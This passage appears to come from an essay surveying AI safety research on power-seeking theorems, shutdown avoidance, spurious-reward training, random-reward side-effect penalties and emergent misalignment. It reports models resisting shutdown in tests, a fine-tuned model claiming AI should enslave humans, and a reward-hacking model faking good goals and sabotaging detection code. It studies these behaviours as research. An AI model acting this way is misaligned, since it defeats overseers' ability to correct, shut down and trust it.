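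A weaker use of counting is easier to defend. In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, one participant imagined filling an enormous network with random parameters. A few settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The post's author accepted this as a reasonable starting point but offered a comparison from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both agreed that the count is some evidence, but they disagreed about how much it should matter after considering the selection process, which counting possible minds cannot settle.

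### Whether there is a goal to draw

Belrose and Pope also deny that a trained network must have a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal. In their view, training produces habits suited to particular situations, and people describe some patterns in those habits as goals. Their example is a hospital planning system that generates N treatment plans, uses a second network to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect a larger N to produce plans that exploit the second network's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room all day and never operate, but not plans to blackmail the hospital's management.

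The example is evidence against an ambitious drive for power, but not against harm. A hospital that never operates is bad for its patients, and this happens because the system optimises hard for a score that leaves out what matters, as the robot does when it maximises food in a valley that also needs water.

Turner later rejected much of the reasoning that people had based on his theorems. He points out that in common reinforcement-learning algorithms, the reward controls how strongly each update changes the network. If an output receives twice the reward (in practice, after subtracting the expected reward), the algorithm increases its probability by roughly twice as much. Nothing in this calculation makes the reward function the network's goal. Turner now counts his two papers on power-seeking among the counting arguments he considers irrelevant, and thinks he lost thousands of hours of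 work to the mistaken picture of reward maximisers.

Critics replied that the algorithms are still designed to increase reward, and that some systems search explicitly for high-scoring actions. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, for example, looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Turner answered that it plays extremely well even without this search. His argument excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, which he considers more dangerous. That exception matters more now than when he wrote, because developers train many current systems to carry out long tasks on their own.

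### Carrying the shutdown result over to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to apply the power-seeking theorems to goals shaped by training. They divide the states of an MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward vector under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For *CoinRun*, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They assume the agent learns a goal drawn uniformly from this set.

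The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down gives it the reward of the shutdown state once. Carrying on lets it reach other new states, including some it can return to again and again, and none of the states from training. All rewards are zero or more. The proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to one of the states it can return to. If γ is high enough, V is greater than 1.
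2. If shutting down is optimal, its reward r must be at least V times the other state's reward r′, so r is greater than r′.
3. Swapping the two rewards doesn't affect behaviour in training, so the new reward vector is also in the set.
4. Returning to the other state is now worth at least V × r, while shutting down is worth only r′. The agent therefore carries on.

If the agent can revisit n states often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead it to avoid shutdown, as in Turner and Tadepalli's result.

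The chance that the agent shuts down depends heavily on how the model scores shutdown. The table gives this chance when γ is 0.9, the other states have independent uniform rewards, and the agent can stay in any of them forever, so V = 10.

| Rewards | One other state | Two other states |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1, shutdown pays once | 5% | 0.3% |
| Between −1 and 0, shutdown pays once | 95% | 90% |
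| Either range, shutdown pays at every later step | 50% | 33% |

The second row only subtracts 1 from every reward. This would normally leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, but here shutting down stops the rewards, so the agent can avoid all later negative ones. Krakovna and Kramar would like to relax several assumptions, including that rewards are non-negative, that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.

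Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects mainly to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a random pick. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Under the assumption, the chance of walking away is no more than half. But people who have learned not to steal other things are unlikely to steal an albino snake, and Thorstad argues that current AI systems generalise in a similar way because they learn to represent features such as theft.

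The parody about addition applies here too. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumption held for a network trained to add, the network would answer every unseen sum at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that their theorem still relies on an idealisation, which now concerns compatibility with training rather than optimal behaviour. Thorstad allows that current training might include too little experience of shutdown requests, but that is a claim about training data, which the theorem doesn't establish.

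Tests of real models also fit badly with a random goal. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4, and telling Grok 4 that this instruction overrode all others cut its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. An agent maximising an arbitrary reward would have no reason to respond to such wording. The resistance looks more like the result of conflicting instructions, though none of these tasks let a model do serious harm.

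### Language models rewarded by coin flips

Researchers have trained real systems on rewards that they called random. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model with seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Shao and colleagues report these gains:

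| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

The result did not carry over to other model families. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of work on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

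Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to habits that Qwen already had, such as reasoning in computer code without running it. They found that training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code this way from 65% to over 90%. Changing the prompt could have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a prompt that raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4% without the need for a good reward.

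They suggest that an asymmetry in the training algorithm strengthens such habits. Random rewards raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it. But the algorithm also "clips" large changes, for example by ignoring further pushes once a word's probability has moved by 20%. A word with probability 0.05 can then rise only to 0.06, while the limit for a word with probability 0.9 would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. The upper limit therefore restricts increases in rare behaviour but not in common behaviour.

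Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but find that greater predictability isn't enough to improve them. In their account, a stronger model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer are rewarded by coin flip. They also find gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Others suspect data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. Training may therefore only have helped the model recall answers it had memorised, which could explain much of the original result.

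Chen and colleagues' account can't explain all of the later results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, on exactly the same answers and coin-flip rewards. One version came from the end of pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns mostly from web text. The other came from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. Both improved on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the earlier version had written the answers, its own accuracy rose by 0.6 points on average and the later version's by 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain why the later version gained more, because both learners had the same number of wrong answers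 rewarded by chance.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random words. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that noise can help a model use abilities it already has, if the prompt draws on them.

Their most striking figures come from the best runs, though. In the experiment with identical answers, one run reached 80%, but the average gain from those answers was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires marking the answers, so the selection brings back the information about correctness that the coin flips left out.

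### Why a coin flip is not a random reward function

None of these coin-flip experiments tests what happens when an agent maximises a random reward function. A reward function gives the same outcome the same score every time. If the algorithm flips a new coin for each answer, the expected reward is 1/2 whatever the model writes, so every policy is optimal.

A true test of a random reward would draw the scores once and keep them fixed. Suppose each problem has 100 possible answers, one of them correct, and each answer gets a permanent random score. A model that maximised these scores would always give the highest-scoring answer to each problem and be right 1% of the time, however good it was before training.

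Shao and colleagues' experiments that rewarded wrong answers come closer to such a test, because they gave the model something definite to maximise. A perfect maximiser would have learned to answer wrongly, but accuracy rose by 24.1 points. This supports Turner's warning against treating a trained network as a maximiser of its training reward. It is weak evidence about longer or more effective training, and contamination may have contributed to the gain here too.

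### A random reward that restrains an agent

In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli used a fixed random reward function in a very different way. They worked in SafeLife, a set of game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move or die out. An agent had a task, such as creating or removing certain patterns, and could easily destroy other patterns along the way without having been told which of them mattered.

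The agent received a reward for its task and a penalty based on one randomly generated reward function. For each action, the method estimated how much of this random reward the agent could collect after taking the action, and how much it could collect after doing nothing instead. The penalty was proportional to the absolute difference between the two estimates. Agents with the penalty still completed their tasks and caused fewer side effects.

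The random reward could help because the agent never pursued it and only had to keep its ability to do so roughly constant. Destroying things tends to change what an agent can achieve for many different goals. Suppose a random reward gives each pattern on a board its own weight, equally likely to be positive or negative, and adds up the weights of the patterns that survive. Since the agent could remove any pattern, permanently destroying one lowers the attainable reward if its weight is positive and leaves it unchanged if its weight is negative. An agent that destroys ten patterns avoids any penalty only if all ten weights are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

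The random reward has to depend on the same parts of the world as the designer's values, but it can be nearly orthogonal to those values because it does not have to match the designer's judgement of whether a pattern is good. For example, a reward that depended only on the agent's own position would protect a pattern only if destroying the pattern affected where the agent could go.

Because the penalty also applies to increases, it discourages an agent from gaining power, but it can discourage useful actions too. A heavy enough penalty would stop the agent from doing anything.

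The later penalty in *Correlated Proxies* and Yang and colleagues' joint objective also restrain an agent without needing a list of everything valuable, but neither uses a random reward.

### The structure of learned goals

If training left behind something like a random reward, its failures should be unrelated to one another. Experiments from 2025 instead found failures that occur together. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them to the user. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selection of questions unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. This effect, which became known as *emergent misalignment*, did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally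 flawed, so the first model had apparently learned something about the intention behind it.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a similar spread from reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass programming tests. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those ways worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to have good goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

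A commenter on the forum essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* takes emergent misalignment as evidence that models have something like a general concept of evil. This concept would cover bad code, false medical advice and support for Hitler, and one or a few directions in the network's internal activity often control it.

The essay argues that people's values must have few dimensions for anyone to learn them. It uses a bound by Abbeel and Ng on how many demonstrations are enough for a learner to match an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k features. With γ = 0.99 and a small permitted error, the bound is about 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for ten. These numbers are sufficient for a guarantee, but a learner might need far fewer.

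Two studies that the essay quotes give more direct evidence. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* splits preferences into 2,048 independent components, ordered by how much variation each explains. The first component was the most informative, and most of the best-performing components among the first 100 came before the fortieth. *Alignment is Localized* found that four components, which held about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training on a model.

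A concept can be complex even if a model represents it with only a few dimensions. One commenter notes that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but that nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already represents what elephants are like. Human values can therefore take a long description, as Yudkowsky claims, and still appear in a trained model as a position on a few scales.

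A random goal is nearly orthogonal to the designer's only if the number of dimensions, n, is large, because the typical correlation between them is 1/√n. The table below assumes that a trained system's goal and the designer's both lie in the same k dimensions, and that the direction of the system's goal within them is still random. The last column gives the designer's typical gain or loss, in standard deviations, under the earlier model in which an agent chooses among a million outcomes.

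| Dimensions the goals share | Typical correlation | Effect on the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.05 |
| 100 | ±0.1 | ±0.5 |
| 10 | ±0.32 | ±1.5 |
| 4 | ±0.5 | ±2.4 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±4.9 |

With few shared dimensions, pursuing the system's goal probably either helps or hurts the designer a good deal. In the last row, the system has either the designer's values or their exact reverse. Training on human feedback presumably makes a goal that helps the designer far more likely, but emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of further training can move a model some way in the other direction.

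The table probably exaggerates the effect in both directions, because a few components that explain a model's behaviour on tested questions may not capture how it would rank a million unfamiliar outcomes. In *Alignment is Localized*, about 85% of the variance lay outside the four components. Differences in that 85% might hardly affect ordinary answers but matter a lot to an agent that searches for extreme outcomes, as a single trap among 100 end states does.

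A structured goal that is closely related to what the designer wants, and not the reverse of it, can also be harmful. For example, developers reward passing the tests because that goal agrees with their values on most programming tasks, but a capable enough system may achieve it best by tampering with the tests.
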